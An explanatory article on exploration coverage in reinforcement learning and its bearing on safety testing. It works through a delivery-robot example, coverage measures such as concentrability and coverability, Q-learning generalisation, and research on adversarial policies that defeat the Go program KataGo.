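# Exploration coverage in reinforcement learning and what it means for safety testing

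## Agents that produce their own training data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by acting and observing the results. A program learning to steer a drone, for example, tries manoeuvres without being told which are correct, receives a numerical score after each one, and shifts towards behaviour that earns higher scores. The program therefore learns from the situations its own behaviour leads it into, and situations it rarely enters have little effect on it. Exploration coverage is the extent to which the situations it enters represent the ones that matter. Coverage matters for safety because a dangerous situation may well be a rare one. Engineers face the same problem when they test the finished program, since their tests also miss some situations.

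### The basic vocabulary

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is its *environment*. Even a robot's own motors and sensors usually count as environment, because the agent can send them commands but cannot change them at will. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, takes an *action* and gets a single number as a *reward*. It aims to maximize total reward over time, so an action that brings an immediate reward can still be a bad one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats the whole field as a framework for making sequential decisions when consequences are delayed and information is limited.

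A *state* is a full description of the situation, including everything that affects what happens next. An observation may contain less information. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many locations, each of which may require a different action. Theorists often simplify by assuming that the observation reveals the state, and the worked example below does the same.

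An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. A policy can be deterministic, or it can give each action a probability. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, after which a new run begins. For a chatbot, an episode might be one conversation, and its length would depend on both the user and the chatbot.

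Learning can take millions of steps, so engineers often train policies in a *simulator*, a program that computes how the environment would respond, where a crash does no physical damage. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, trained a policy for a package-delivery drone over 20 million time steps. But a simulator leaves things out, and *RL-STPA* lists sensor noise, delays in the motors' response and environmental disturbances among the things a drone may first encounter in real use.

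The mathematical form of all this is the *Markov decision process*. The version for episodes that Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, use has six parts:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward for each state and action;
- a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode;
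- a starting state.

"Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. This is a requirement on how the state is defined more than on the world. For example, if a robot's speed affects what happens next on ice, the state should include its speed.

### A delivery robot and an icy ledge

In a small example that makes the quantities easy to compute, a delivery robot follows a route with ten points at which it must either brake or coast, and the right choice differs from point to point. A wrong choice ends the episode harmlessly, with the robot stopped where it is. Ten right choices bring it to an icy ledge, where it falls if it brakes and crosses safely if it coasts.

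The robot can thus act in eleven states, with two actions in each, which gives twenty-two *state-action pairs* (a state together with one action the agent can take there). The environment is not random, so any randomness in an episode comes from the policy.

Suppose the untrained policy picks each action with probability one half. The robot reaches the ledge only after ten right choices in a row, which has probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. In 1,000 episodes, it will reach the ledge about once on average, but the probability that it never does is (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000, or about 0.38. A 95% chance of at least one visit requires about 3,070 episodes.

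When the robot reaches the ledge, it falls only if it brakes, and the random policy brakes there half the time. The pair "on the ledge, brake" comes up once in 2,048 episodes, so a log of 1,000 random episodes has a probability of about 0.61 of containing no sign that the robot can fall.

### How often a policy visits each pair

The *visit distribution* of a policy records how often the policy meets each state-action pair. Theorists call it the occupancy measure. For a policy π, a step h, a state s and an action a, it is

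d_h^π(s, a) = P(s_h = s, a_h = a | π),

the probability that at step h of an episode the agent is in state s and takes action a, given that it follows π. The whole distribution follows from the starting state by repeating two operations. To get from states to pairs, multiply the probability of being in s by the probability that the policy then takes a:

d_h^π(s, a) = d_h^π(s) · π(a | s).

To get to the next step, add up all the ways of arriving in a state s′:

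d_{h+1}^π(s′) = Σ d_h^π(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a), summed over all pairs (s, a).

The environment supplies P and the policy supplies π(a | s). Each step multiplies by both, so a modest change in the policy can have a very large effect on the probability of reaching states many steps away. The table shows the size of this effect for the robot by comparing the random policy with one that makes each of the ten choices correctly 90% of the time.

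| Expected visits in 1,000 episodes | Right half the time | Right nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fifth choice | 62.5 | 656 |
| Tenth choice | 2.0 | 387 |
| Icy ledge | 1.0 | 349 |

Half of the random policy's decisions are first choices, and one in 2,047 is made on the ledge. Researchers have several formal measures of whether such a distribution is good enough, all of which start from these visit probabilities.

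### The loop between policy and data

Xie and colleagues describe the standard procedure for learning by interaction as a series of rounds. In each round, the learner selects a policy, runs it for one episode and observes the resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards. It can use everything observed so far to select the next policy, which in turn affects the data it collects.

Suppose the robot's designers give it one point for each right choice. Early episodes consist almost entirely of the first few choices, so the policy learns those. As its early choices improve, the robot gets further along the route and produces data on later choices, so here the loop widens what the agent sees. In time the robot reaches the ledge in a third of its episodes instead of one in a thousand.

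It can also stop the agent from returning to a state. Suppose the first visit to the ledge ends in a fall with a heavy penalty, and training then steers the policy towards the wrong tenth choice, which loses only one point. The agent stops visiting the ledge, so it has no chance to find out that coasting works. How likely this is depends on the exploration strategy, which is how the agent chooses actions to learn and not only to collect reward.

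Supervised learning has no such loop. To train a classifier that recognises ice in photographs, engineers collect labelled photographs beforehand, and the classifier's mistakes do not change the collection. Even a single photograph of black ice is used on every pass through the collection, however badly the classifier handles it. In reinforcement learning, the mix of states in the training data changes with the policy. *SafeAdapt* (2026), a paper on updating policies without making them less safe, calls this a "circular dependency".

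This is an old difficulty for neural networks. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) reported the first deep-learning model to learn control directly from high-dimensional input such as a game screen. It noted that successive states are highly correlated, whereas most deep-learning algorithms assume independent samples, and that the data distribution changes as the algorithm learns new behaviours. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, adds that, unlike in supervised learning, credit for a good outcome has to go to a whole sequence of decisions, such as the eleven choices that take the robot across the ledge.

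Many systems store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, so the agent can learn many times from a single visit to a state. This helps with rare states, but the buffer has no data on states that no episode has reached.

*Offline reinforcement learning* removes the interaction altogether. The learner receives a fixed set of recorded steps, such as historical data or expert demonstrations, and cannot try anything for itself. Training then looks much like the supervised case, but the loop returns when the finished policy starts to act, because the policy may lead the agent to places the records don't cover. If the recorded robots all stopped at or before the tenth choice, a learner could still combine their records into ten right choices, and its robot would then reach the ledge with no data about ice.

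*SafeAdapt* avoids the circularity in another way. For every state in which at least one action is unsafe, it lists the safe actions and restricts the policy to them. The list does not depend on where the policy goes, so the guarantee covers any path the updated policy can take in the original task. For the delivery robot, the only entry is to coast when on the ledge. But the method assumes a labeller that can mark any state-action pair as safe or unsafe, so someone must first know that the ledge exists and which action is unsafe there. Such a labeller is easy to supply for twenty-two pairs and much harder to supply for a robot whose states are camera images.

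### Requirements, failures and risky regions

A *safety requirement* specifies a harm that the agent must not cause, sometimes with a probability that its users will tolerate. The robot's requirement is that it must not fall. A *failure* is an episode in which the agent violates the requirement. Stopping at the fourth choice spoils a delivery but is not a failure, because the robot does not fall.

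The requirement needs stating separately from the reward because a robot can earn a high reward and still fail the requirement. Senczyszyn and colleagues point out that standard training maximises reward without explicit attention to the worst case. Suppose that in service one delivery in a hundred crosses the ledge, because few customers live beyond it. A robot that always brakes on the ledge, but does everything else right, still completes 99 deliveries out of 100, so its average score is good.

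Senczyszyn and colleagues take their terms from System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed. It treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst begins with losses, such as a person's death or injury, works back to the hazards that could lead to them, and writes a constraint against each hazard. For the drone, one hazard is flying too close to an obstacle, and the constraint is a minimum separation of 0.25 metres. The analyst then looks for *unsafe control actions*, which lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment.

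In that method, a hazard is a state the system should never enter, which excludes states it must pass through to do its job. The ledge is therefore not a hazard, because the robot has to cross it to reach some of its customers. It is a *risky region*, a set of states in which a wrong action can cause the harm that the requirement forbids. Braking is right at some points of the route but disastrous on the ledge. Senczyszyn and colleagues describe this category of unsafe action as the correct type in the wrong context. Keeping the robot off the ledge would satisfy the requirement, but some customers would not get their deliveries. If the robot is to make those deliveries, somebody has to find out how it behaves on the ledge.

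### Training, testing and deployment

A claim about how often an agent enters a risky region means little unless it specifies which episodes it covers. *Training visits* come from all the policies the agent went through while learning, including early ones that performed poorly. *Test visits* usually come from the finished policy, which engineers hold fixed and run from starting points they choose. The *deployment distribution* describes how often each situation arises once the agent is in use.

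The three can differ widely for the robot. It encounters the ledge in 1 in 1,024 training episodes when it chooses at random, but in 1 in 100 deliveries in service, about ten times as often. A thousand random training episodes could easily miss the ledge, while a thousand deliveries would cross it about ten times on average, with about a 1 in 23,000 chance of never crossing it.

The tester can choose how often the robot is on the ledge during testing. If she runs 100 ordinary deliveries, the probability that none of them reaches the ledge is about 0.37. She can also start every test with the robot on the ledge. Senczyszyn and colleagues did something similar when they tested how their drone avoids obstacles. They started each test at a fixed distance from an obstacle, with the target on the far side. But in the full mission, the drone starts on a launch pad and flies through open air before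 it reaches the forest.

Starting close to the danger makes failures easier to observe, but the share of failed tests is then no longer the failure rate in service. For the robot the conversion is simple:

probability of a fall per delivery = probability of reaching the ledge × probability of braking there.

If the robot reaches the ledge in 1% of its deliveries and brakes in one ledge test out of five, it will fall in 0.01 × 0.2 of its deliveries, or 1 in 500. Tests that start on the ledge measure only the probability of braking, so the probability of reaching the ledge must be measured separately.

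It also assumes that the ledge behaves the same way in the test as in deployment. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies whose environment changes after training. They used algorithms designed to respect safety constraints to train policies to manage diabetes in a clinical simulator. Policies that met the constraints in training frequently violated safety requirements on new patients. Safety improved when the researchers added a filter that used a learned model of the patient's response to block unsafe actions. The patients were simulated, so the size of the effect in a clinic is unknown.

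*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) lists biased or insufficient exploration, changes to the transition probabilities, and differences between the states met in training and in deployment as separate obstacles to safety. More visits can fix insufficient exploration, but they help much less when a new patient's body responds differently to the same dose. The robot could have the same problem. A thousand visits to a simulated ledge would teach it what to do on simulated ice, but if real ice is slicker, coasting may not be safe there.

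## What it means to cover the state-action space

A log of 1,000 random training episodes contains, on average, about 90% of the delivery robot's state-action pairs, but it probably contains no evidence that the robot can fall. Whether the log has good coverage depends on the measure. Five measures are worth distinguishing because each is used to answer a different question.

### Counting visits

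The simplest measure is the fraction of pairs that the agent has visited at least once. If N(s, a) is the number of visits to a pair in the data, then

fraction visited = (number of pairs with N(s, a) ≥ 1) / (number of pairs).

This measures how much of the space the agent has seen at all. The robot sees 19.7 of the 22 pairs on average. Most of the shortfall comes from the two ledge pairs at the end of the route, each of which is usually missing.

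A stricter measure is the minimum number of visits, which is the smallest N(s, a) over all pairs. It shows whether the agent has tried everything often enough to learn what happens. One try is enough for the robot, because nothing in its environment is random. But if braking on the ledge caused a fall only one time in ten, the robot would need 22 tries to have a 90% chance of seeing one. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) analyses an algorithm that applies this idea by treating a state as "known" once the agent has tried every action there at least m times. The random log usually fails this standard, because the minimum is zero in about 92% of such logs.

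Both counts treat all pairs alike, including any that the agent cannot reach, so a single unreachable state keeps the fraction below 100% and the minimum at zero forever. When the states are camera images, nearly every image is new, so engineers count groups of similar images instead.

### How evenly the visits are spread

The entropy of the visit distribution measures how evenly the agent spreads its visits. If d(s, a) is the share of all its decisions that fall on a pair, then

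entropy = −Σ d(s, a) · log d(s, a), summed over all pairs.

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is highest when the agent visits every state-action pair equally often, so *SUN* (2026), a paper on novelty-seeking agents, equates maximum entropy over states with uniform coverage of the state space.

For 22 pairs, the maximum entropy is 4.46 bits. The random policy reaches 2.99 bits, about the same as an even spread over eight pairs. No policy could reach the maximum here, because an agent that tries both actions equally often at the first choice ends half its episodes there and so reaches the second choice less often.

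Deleting every ledge visit from the random data would lower the entropy by only about 0.005 bits, because a state-action pair with a tiny share of the visits adds a tiny term to the sum. A designer who tracked only entropy might not notice that the data no longer covered the ledge.

### Comparing the data with what a policy might do

The concentrability coefficient compares the data with the policies that a learner might end up using. Let μ_h(s, a) be the probability that a record from step h of the data shows the pair (s, a), and let Π be the class of policies under consideration. Then

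C_conc(μ) = the maximum of d_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a) over all policies π in Π, steps h and pairs (s, a).

The coefficient measures how badly the data can under-represent what some policy does. Each ledge action appears once in 2,048 episodes of the random data, while a policy that makes ten right choices and then brakes takes one of those actions in every episode, so the ratio is 2,048. No other state-action pair has a higher ratio, so the coefficient is 2,048 when Π is the class of all policies.

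The coefficient limits how much an error can grow when the policy changes. Suppose a learner's predictions for the eleventh step are off by 0.0001 on average over the random data. All of that error could come from one rare pair. For the policy that always brakes on the ledge, the average error could then be 2,048 times as large, or about 0.2. Xie and colleagues explain that fitted Q-iteration, a standard offline algorithm, needs a number of samples that grows polynomially with this coefficient but doesn't depend explicitly on the number of states. If some policy in Π reaches a pair that never appears in the data, the coefficient is infinite.

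The coefficient describes the procedure that generates the data, so a particular log may contain no data from the ledge even when the coefficient is finite.

### What the best possible data would achieve

The coverability coefficient, which Xie and colleagues introduced, removes the data from the definition by choosing the best data distribution imaginable:

C_cov = the minimum of C_conc(μ) over all data distributions μ.

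This makes the coefficient a property of the environment and the policy class, and it measures the best coverage that any data could achieve. For the robot, the coefficient is 3 if we treat the end of an episode as one state with one dummy action. From the second step onwards, only three state-action pairs are then possible at each step: the two actions at the current point of the route, and the dummy action in the ended state. If each pair makes up a third of the data for that step, no policy visits a pair more than three times as often as it appears in the data.

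So the environment is easy to cover, and the random data cover it badly. Poor coverage can also be due to the environment itself. Suppose there are no wrong choices, but the path forks ten times and the branches never rejoin, so that it ends at 1,024 different doors with two possible actions at each. Random data again include each final pair once in 2,048 episodes on average, and their concentrability coefficient is again 2,048. The coverability coefficient is now 2,048 as well, because for each final pair there is a policy that reaches it with certainty, and no distribution can give all 2,048 pairs a probability above 1/2,048. Random data are therefore as good as data can be on the branching route, whereas a better way of collecting data could make an enormous difference on the way to the ledge.

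Xie and colleagues also prove that coverability equals a sum that is easier to calculate. The *reachability* of a pair at a given step is the highest probability with which any policy in the class visits it there. Their identity is

C_cov = the maximum over steps h of Σ max_π d_h^π(s, a), summed over all pairs (s, a).

For the ledge step the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which agrees with the direct argument. The general proof is short enough to check:

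- Suppose a distribution μ_h achieves a coefficient C. Then every pair's reachability is at most C · μ_h(s, a). Adding up over all pairs gives a sum of at most C, because the probabilities μ_h(s, a) add up to 1.
- Now call the sum of reachabilities Z, and choose μ_h(s, a) to be the pair's reachability divided by Z. No policy visits a pair more often than its reachability, so no ratio exceeds Z.

The sum therefore equals the best coefficient at that step. Since the data distribution for each step can be chosen separately, taking the maximum over steps gives the identity. Coverability is low when different policies mostly visit the same parts of the state-action space, and high when they can reach many parts that do not overlap.

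The identity also explains why a huge state space can be easy to cover. Suppose the robot's camera can produce a million different images of the ledge. The policy determines whether the robot gets to the ledge, but the light and the camera determine which image it sees there. Each image has a reachability of about one in a million, and these add up to 1, so the coefficient stays at 3, whereas the fraction of pairs visited would fall to nearly zero. Xie and colleagues prove that the coefficient does not grow with the number of images when each image identifies the underlying state. They prove the same for background events, such as passing traffic, that the agent's actions do not affect.

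### Low coverability and learning by interaction

The main theorem of Xie and colleagues is that low coverability suffices for an agent to learn efficiently by interaction, even if it does not know which data distribution would be best. They measure the agent's *regret*, which is the total reward it loses over T episodes compared with the best policy. They scale rewards so that an episode earns at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of an existing algorithm called GOLF is at most of the order of

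H · √(C_cov · T · log(TH|F| / δ) · log T),

where F is the set of value functions that the learner considers, and a value function predicts the total reward still to come from each pair. The loss per episode therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. The number of states does not appear.

GOLF acts on the most optimistic value function that the data have not yet ruled out. It can lose much reward only when the resulting policy visits state-action pairs on which it has little data, and coverability limits how often that can happen. In the proof, each pair has a burn-in period that lasts until the policies so far have together visited it often enough. The burn-in periods of all pairs together add at most 2 · C_cov to the lost reward at each step, or 6 for the robot.

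The theorem assumes *Bellman completeness*. For each candidate in F, we can compute a new function by adding the immediate reward to the expected value that the candidate predicts for the best next action. Completeness requires F to contain all of these new functions. On the ledge, for example, braking and coasting have different immediate rewards, and completeness fails if no function in F can give both actions their correct values. Making F larger may not fix this, because F must also contain the function computed from each new candidate. Steier remarks that engineers can rarely check the condition in practice.

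Low coverability means that good data exist, but a learner still seems to need enough structure to find and use them. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) studies learners that have a class of policies but no value functions. It constructs a case in which coverability is constant, yet any such learner needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

### Covering one good policy

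The concentrability coefficient demands a lot, since the data must cover every policy in the class, including terrible ones. Offline learning can manage with less. *Single-policy concentrability* uses the same ratio but looks only at the best policy π*:

C*(μ) = the maximum of d_h^π*(s, a) / μ_h(s, a) over all steps h and pairs (s, a).

Suppose the records come from robots that always chose correctly and coasted across the ledge. Then C* is 1, even though the records contain only 11 of the 22 pairs. An offline learner can succeed with them if it is pessimistic, meaning it assigns low value to actions on which it has little data. The records provide good evidence that their route works and no evidence for any other, so the learner follows that route and doesn't need data on braking on the ledge. If the records had left out coasting on the ledge, C* would be infinite, and Steier notes that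 no method could then reliably improve the policy without further assumptions.

When an agent has to explore, the corresponding condition is met in every environment, because using the best policy's own visits as the data distribution always gives a coefficient of 1. The agent still has to find that distribution. Suppose only one of the 2,048 final pairs on the branching route earns a reward. An agent that never repeats itself needs about 1,000 episodes on average to find it, and about a million if the route has twenty forks, but the single-policy coefficient is 1 in both cases.

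Xie and colleagues use a similar tree of choices to show that a less obvious relaxation fails online. It requires only that the data expose the errors in the candidate value functions, which is also sufficient offline. A condition between covering one policy and covering all of them can still be useful, though. *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage* (Liu, Viano and Cevher, 2023) splits the all-policy condition into one part for the policies that a distribution covers well and another for the rest, and obtains a better regret bound in some cases.

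### Visits in proportion to reachability

An agent could also aim to collect data that will work for any reward. In *reward-free exploration*, the agent first explores without a reward. Somebody then specifies one, and the agent must compute a nearly optimal policy for it using only the data already collected. This setting suits designers who expect to revise the reward several times.

Demanding equally many visits to every state would make this impossible, since some states are hard to reach whatever the agent does. Jin and colleagues therefore call a state δ-*significant* at step h if at least one policy reaches it there with probability δ or more. Their algorithm collects episodes from a distribution μ that, with high probability, satisfies

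d_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a) ≤ 2SAH

for every policy π, every δ-significant state s and every action a, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. In other words, each pair must get visits in proportion to its reachability. A state that the best-suited policy reaches half the time must get half as many visits as one that can be reached every time.

The robot has 12 states, counting the ended one, with two actions and eleven steps, so the bound is 528. This guarantees that each ledge action comes up at a rate of at least one in 528 episodes, compared with one in 2,048 for random choices. The gain is modest here but grows quickly with the length of the route. With twenty choices before the ledge, the guaranteed rate is one in 1,848 episodes, compared with about one in two million for random choices.

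The guarantee does not cover states below the threshold. Jin and colleagues set the threshold at δ = ε / (2SH²), where ε is related to the loss of reward that the designers will accept, and show that the states below it can together change the total reward by at most ε/2. The ledge is above any threshold because a policy can reach it every time, and only policies that choose badly reach it rarely.

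The guarantee can leave out a danger that is rare under every policy. Suppose a gust throws the robot into the road once in a million episodes, whatever the robot does. For ε = 0.1 the threshold is about 1 in 29,000, so the guarantee does not cover the gust, although a fleet making 100 million deliveries would meet it about 100 times. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. If the designers count this accident as a thousand times worse than a lost delivery, they must scale all rewards down to fit this range, which lowers ε to 0.0001. The gust then becomes significant, but the main term in the number of episodes grows with 1/ε² and is a million times larger.

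*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) shows that, in the worst case, any method needs on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes to achieve this kind of coverage. The best existing algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. When the reward is known in advance, the bound is SAH³/ε², so preparing for any reward takes about S times as many episodes. For small enough ε, this extra factor disappears if the reward will come from a limited list drawn up beforehand. A team that can write its safety requirements as such a list before collecting data may therefore need much less data.

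### From relative entropy to the worst case

The idea of visits in proportion to something leaves open what the something should be. Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, let the designer decide, by giving each pair a positive weight w(s, a) for its importance or difficulty. The agent then maximises

U_ρ(d) = Σ w(s, a) · log d(s, a) if ρ = 1,

U_ρ(d) = Σ w(s, a)^ρ · d(s, a)^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ) if ρ > 1.

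An extra visit to a pair is worth (w/d)^ρ, so visits to pairs with few visits relative to their weight count for more, and a larger ρ increases the difference. If one pair has half the visits its weight calls for and another has exactly the right number, an extra visit to the first is worth twice as much as one to the second at ρ = 1 and 1,024 times as much at ρ = 10.

Three existing objectives belong to this family. At ρ = 1, the agent minimises the relative entropy from the weights to its visits, a measure of the mismatch between the two distributions. At ρ = 2, it minimises the average of w/d, which with suitable weights is the average error in its estimates of the transition probabilities. As ρ grows without limit, it minimises the largest w/d, so only the worst-covered pair matters. Gu and colleagues sketch a convergence proof for environments where the transition probabilities are known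 and every policy settles into a single long-run pattern of visits.

With equal weights, the case ρ = 1 resembles entropy but penalises unvisited pairs much more heavily. A single pair with no visits makes U_1 minus infinity, because it contributes log 0, but adds only zero to the entropy. Ridel and Cohen use the same sum of logarithms, and show that if the data follow the distribution that maximises it, the ratio of any policy's visit frequencies to those in the data is bounded.

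Working this out for the robot's 22 pairs gives a surprising result:

| How the training data arise | Episodes that reach the ledge | Concentrability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 0.1% | 2,048 |
| Best policy for ρ = 1, equal weights | 34% | 22 |
| Best policy for very large ρ, equal weights | 17% | 12 |

Increasing ρ, which puts more weight on the worst case, halves the visits to the ledge. An episode can end in twelve ways: with one of ten wrong choices, a fall or a crossing. At ρ = 1 the rarest ending is a wrong first choice, which is harmless, and a larger ρ shifts visits towards it until all twelve endings are equally common. Twelve is also the best figure any policy can achieve when every episode begins at the start of the route. Reaching the ideal figure of 3 would require starting some episodes further along.

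If the designers think that braking on the ledge matters more, they have to give that state-action pair a larger weight. If its weight were ten times that of each other pair, and ρ were very large, the robot would brake there in 10 of every 21 episodes instead of one in twelve.

### When 99% of the pairs are not enough

Suppose the robot chooses between two actions at each of 49 points along the route and again on the ledge, which makes 100 state-action pairs. Engineers place the robot at each point in turn and record 1,000 tries of each action as training data, but they forbid braking on the ledge to protect the hardware. The data covers 99% of the pairs but does not include the only dangerous one.

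| Measure | 1,000 random episodes, 22 pairs | The engineers' records, 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of pairs visited | about 90% | 99% |
| Minimum visits | usually 0 | 0 |
| Entropy, as a share of the maximum | 67% | 99.8% |
| Concentrability coefficient | 2,048 | infinite |
| Coverability coefficient | 3 | 3 |

The engineers' records score clearly better than the random logs on the fraction visited and on entropy, even though 39% of the random logs contain a fall and the engineers' records never could. Coverability is the same for both because it does not depend on the data. Only the minimum count and the concentrability coefficient show that the engineers' records are missing something.

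Even those two would have the same values if the missing pair were a harmless wrong turn at the first choice. None of the five formulas measures how much harm a pair can do. Weights do not help with a pair that has no visits, since U_ρ is then minus infinity whether the weight is large or small. Choosing a large weight for the right pair also requires already knowing that the pair is dangerous.

The records cover the policy that chooses correctly and then coasts, with a single-policy coefficient of 2, so a pessimistic offline learner could use them to train a robot that crosses the ledge safely. But they contain no examples of the robot braking on the ledge, so an engineer couldn't use them to find out what happens when it does.

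## What an agent learns in states it has and has not visited

A network trained on the engineers' records would still estimate the value of braking on the ledge. That estimate can be wrong for three reasons. The agent may never visit the dangerous state in training. It may visit the state, learn to avoid it and later forget what it learned. Or it may visit the state only in circumstances that fit both the right rule and a wrong one.

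### One update, in a table and in a network

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates, for each state-action pair, the total reward still to come if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as it can. Call this estimate Q(s, a). After each step, the learner computes a target from the reward r it has just received and its best estimate for the next state s′:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over the actions a′ available in s′.

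The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and we can set it to 1 for the robot. If the episode has ended, the target is just r. The learner then moves its estimate part of the way towards the target, with a step size α:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (y − Q(s, a)).

If the learner keeps its estimates in a table, each update changes only one entry. Suppose the robot earns one point for each right choice and one for crossing the ledge, and loses ten for a fall. All entries start at 0 and α is 1/2. The first fall lowers the entry for braking on the ledge to −5 and leaves the other 21 entries unchanged. On its next visit to the ledge, the robot coasts because the entry for coasting is still 0, which is higher than −5. Before the first visit, both ledge entries are 0 because the programmer chose that starting value, so they contain no information about the ice.

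A neural network has no separate entry for each pair. All its estimates come from one set of parameters θ, and the update becomes

θ ← θ + α · (y − Q(s, a; θ)) · ∇Q(s, a; θ),

where the gradient ∇Q lists how strongly each parameter affects the estimate. Changing the parameters also changes the estimates for other pairs. For a small step, the change at another pair (u, b) is approximately

α · (y − Q(s, a)) · [∇Q(s, a) · ∇Q(u, b)].

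The last factor measures how much the two estimates depend on the same parameters. When the estimates are stored in a table, it is zero for any two different pairs.

A very simple model can show what this does on the ledge, without a full network. Each estimate is the sum of three parameters, one for the action, one for the place and one for the combination of the two. With α = 1/6, an update again closes half the gap between the estimate and its target.

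- Suppose the robot brakes correctly at the first choice and has never seen the ledge. The target is 1, so each of the three parameters rises by 1/6. The parameter for braking also counts on the ledge, where the estimate for braking is now 0.17 and the estimate for coasting is 0. After one success on dry ground, the robot would brake on ice.
- Suppose instead that all parameters are 0 and the robot falls. The estimate for braking on the ledge drops to −5, as it did in the table. But the estimate for coasting there drops to −1.67, because it shares the parameter for the place. The right tenth choice now has a target of 1 − 1.67 = −0.67, while a wrong one has a target of 0. Training therefore steers the robot away from the ledge before it has ever tried coasting.

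If the robot stored its estimates in a table, the right tenth choice would still have a target of 1, and the robot would return to the ledge and coast. The network's estimate for coasting fell because its estimates share parameters, even though the robot had no evidence about coasting. This sharing also makes networks useful, since a robot that learns to brake at one kerb may then brake correctly at kerbs it has never seen.

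### States the agent never met

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tested how far this kind of generalisation went in a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning. The network played Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player earns points by running along the line segments of a grid, and the episode ends when one of five enemies touches the player.

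The researchers sorted states by which policies can reach them. *On-policy* states are those the trained policy reaches with more than a tiny probability. *Off-policy* states are those some other policy could reach. *Unreachable* states are valid under the rules of the game, but no policy can reach them from the usual start. To put the agent in off-policy states, they made it take 10 or 20 random actions mid-game or take over a game that a human or a different agent had begun. For unreachable states, they built their own version of Amidar, in which they could add a line segment, fill in some segments in advance, remove or shift enemies, or move the player's starting position.

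In one example, filling in a single segment cut the agent's reward by about a factor of ten, even though the change left the agent no further from finishing the level. The agent did worst in two versions of the game, one with filled segments and one with new starting positions. In these it mostly stood still and often ended the episode without completing a segment. Neither version was much harder than the ordinary game. Agents trained with filled segments earned 77% of what the ordinary agent earned in the ordinary game, and agents trained with new starting positions earned 90%.

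An engineer could not have relied on low value estimates from the network to detect when the agent was about to fail. In ordinary play, the network's errors were small, and its estimates were too high about as often as they were too low. In the off-policy and unreachable states, it always overestimated future reward, and the overestimates tended to be largest in the conditions where the agent earned least.

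Witty and colleagues also began each training episode with 50 random actions, which nearly doubled total reward in the games that humans had begun and in all the tests with unreachable states. Making some layers of the network smaller also helped. Training until the score stopped rising gave the agent more data but made generalisation slightly worse, perhaps because a policy that has stopped changing keeps visiting the same states. These results come from one game and a network design from 2018, so we can't infer from them how brittle a newer agent would be.

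### Go positions that defeated KataGo

A much stronger program had a similar weakness. KataGo, the best publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by *self-play*, playing against itself and training on the games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its move in any position but could not access the network's parameters.

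The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and its training used less than 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. It won 72% even when KataGo searched 10 million nodes per move. Yet the adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect from capture. Human experts learned this strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

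Wang and colleagues had reasoned that KataGo would already have encountered any easy-to-find weakness during self-play and learned to defend against it. KataGo was still vulnerable to the ring attack after training equivalent to over 15,000 days on a single graphics processor.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) examined three attempts at a defence. The first was by KataGo's developer. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from hand-written ring positions, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The new versions defended well against the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against them. One, whose rings were larger than the original adversary's, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was searching heavily. Another found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo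 gives away two stones and the rules then forbid the recapture it needs. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version, with KataGo at a lower search setting that was still superhuman.

The second defence alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, found another ring attack and won 81% of its games at a moderate search setting. It had more trouble when KataGo searched further.

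For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of network, but ring attacks beat it too. Having ruled out the type of network, they considered self-play the likely cause, because playing an opponent with identical strengths and reasoning may discourage exploration. This is an argument by elimination, and a count of how often rings occurred in the self-play games would be more direct evidence.

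The failed defences also show that an agent may learn less than one would hope from visiting a dangerous kind of state. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on, but this carried over poorly to rings of a slightly different shape. A person sees little difference between rings and defends against all of them in much the same way. A tester who grouped all ring positions together would have concluded that training had covered them.

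### Dangers the agent learned to avoid and then forgot

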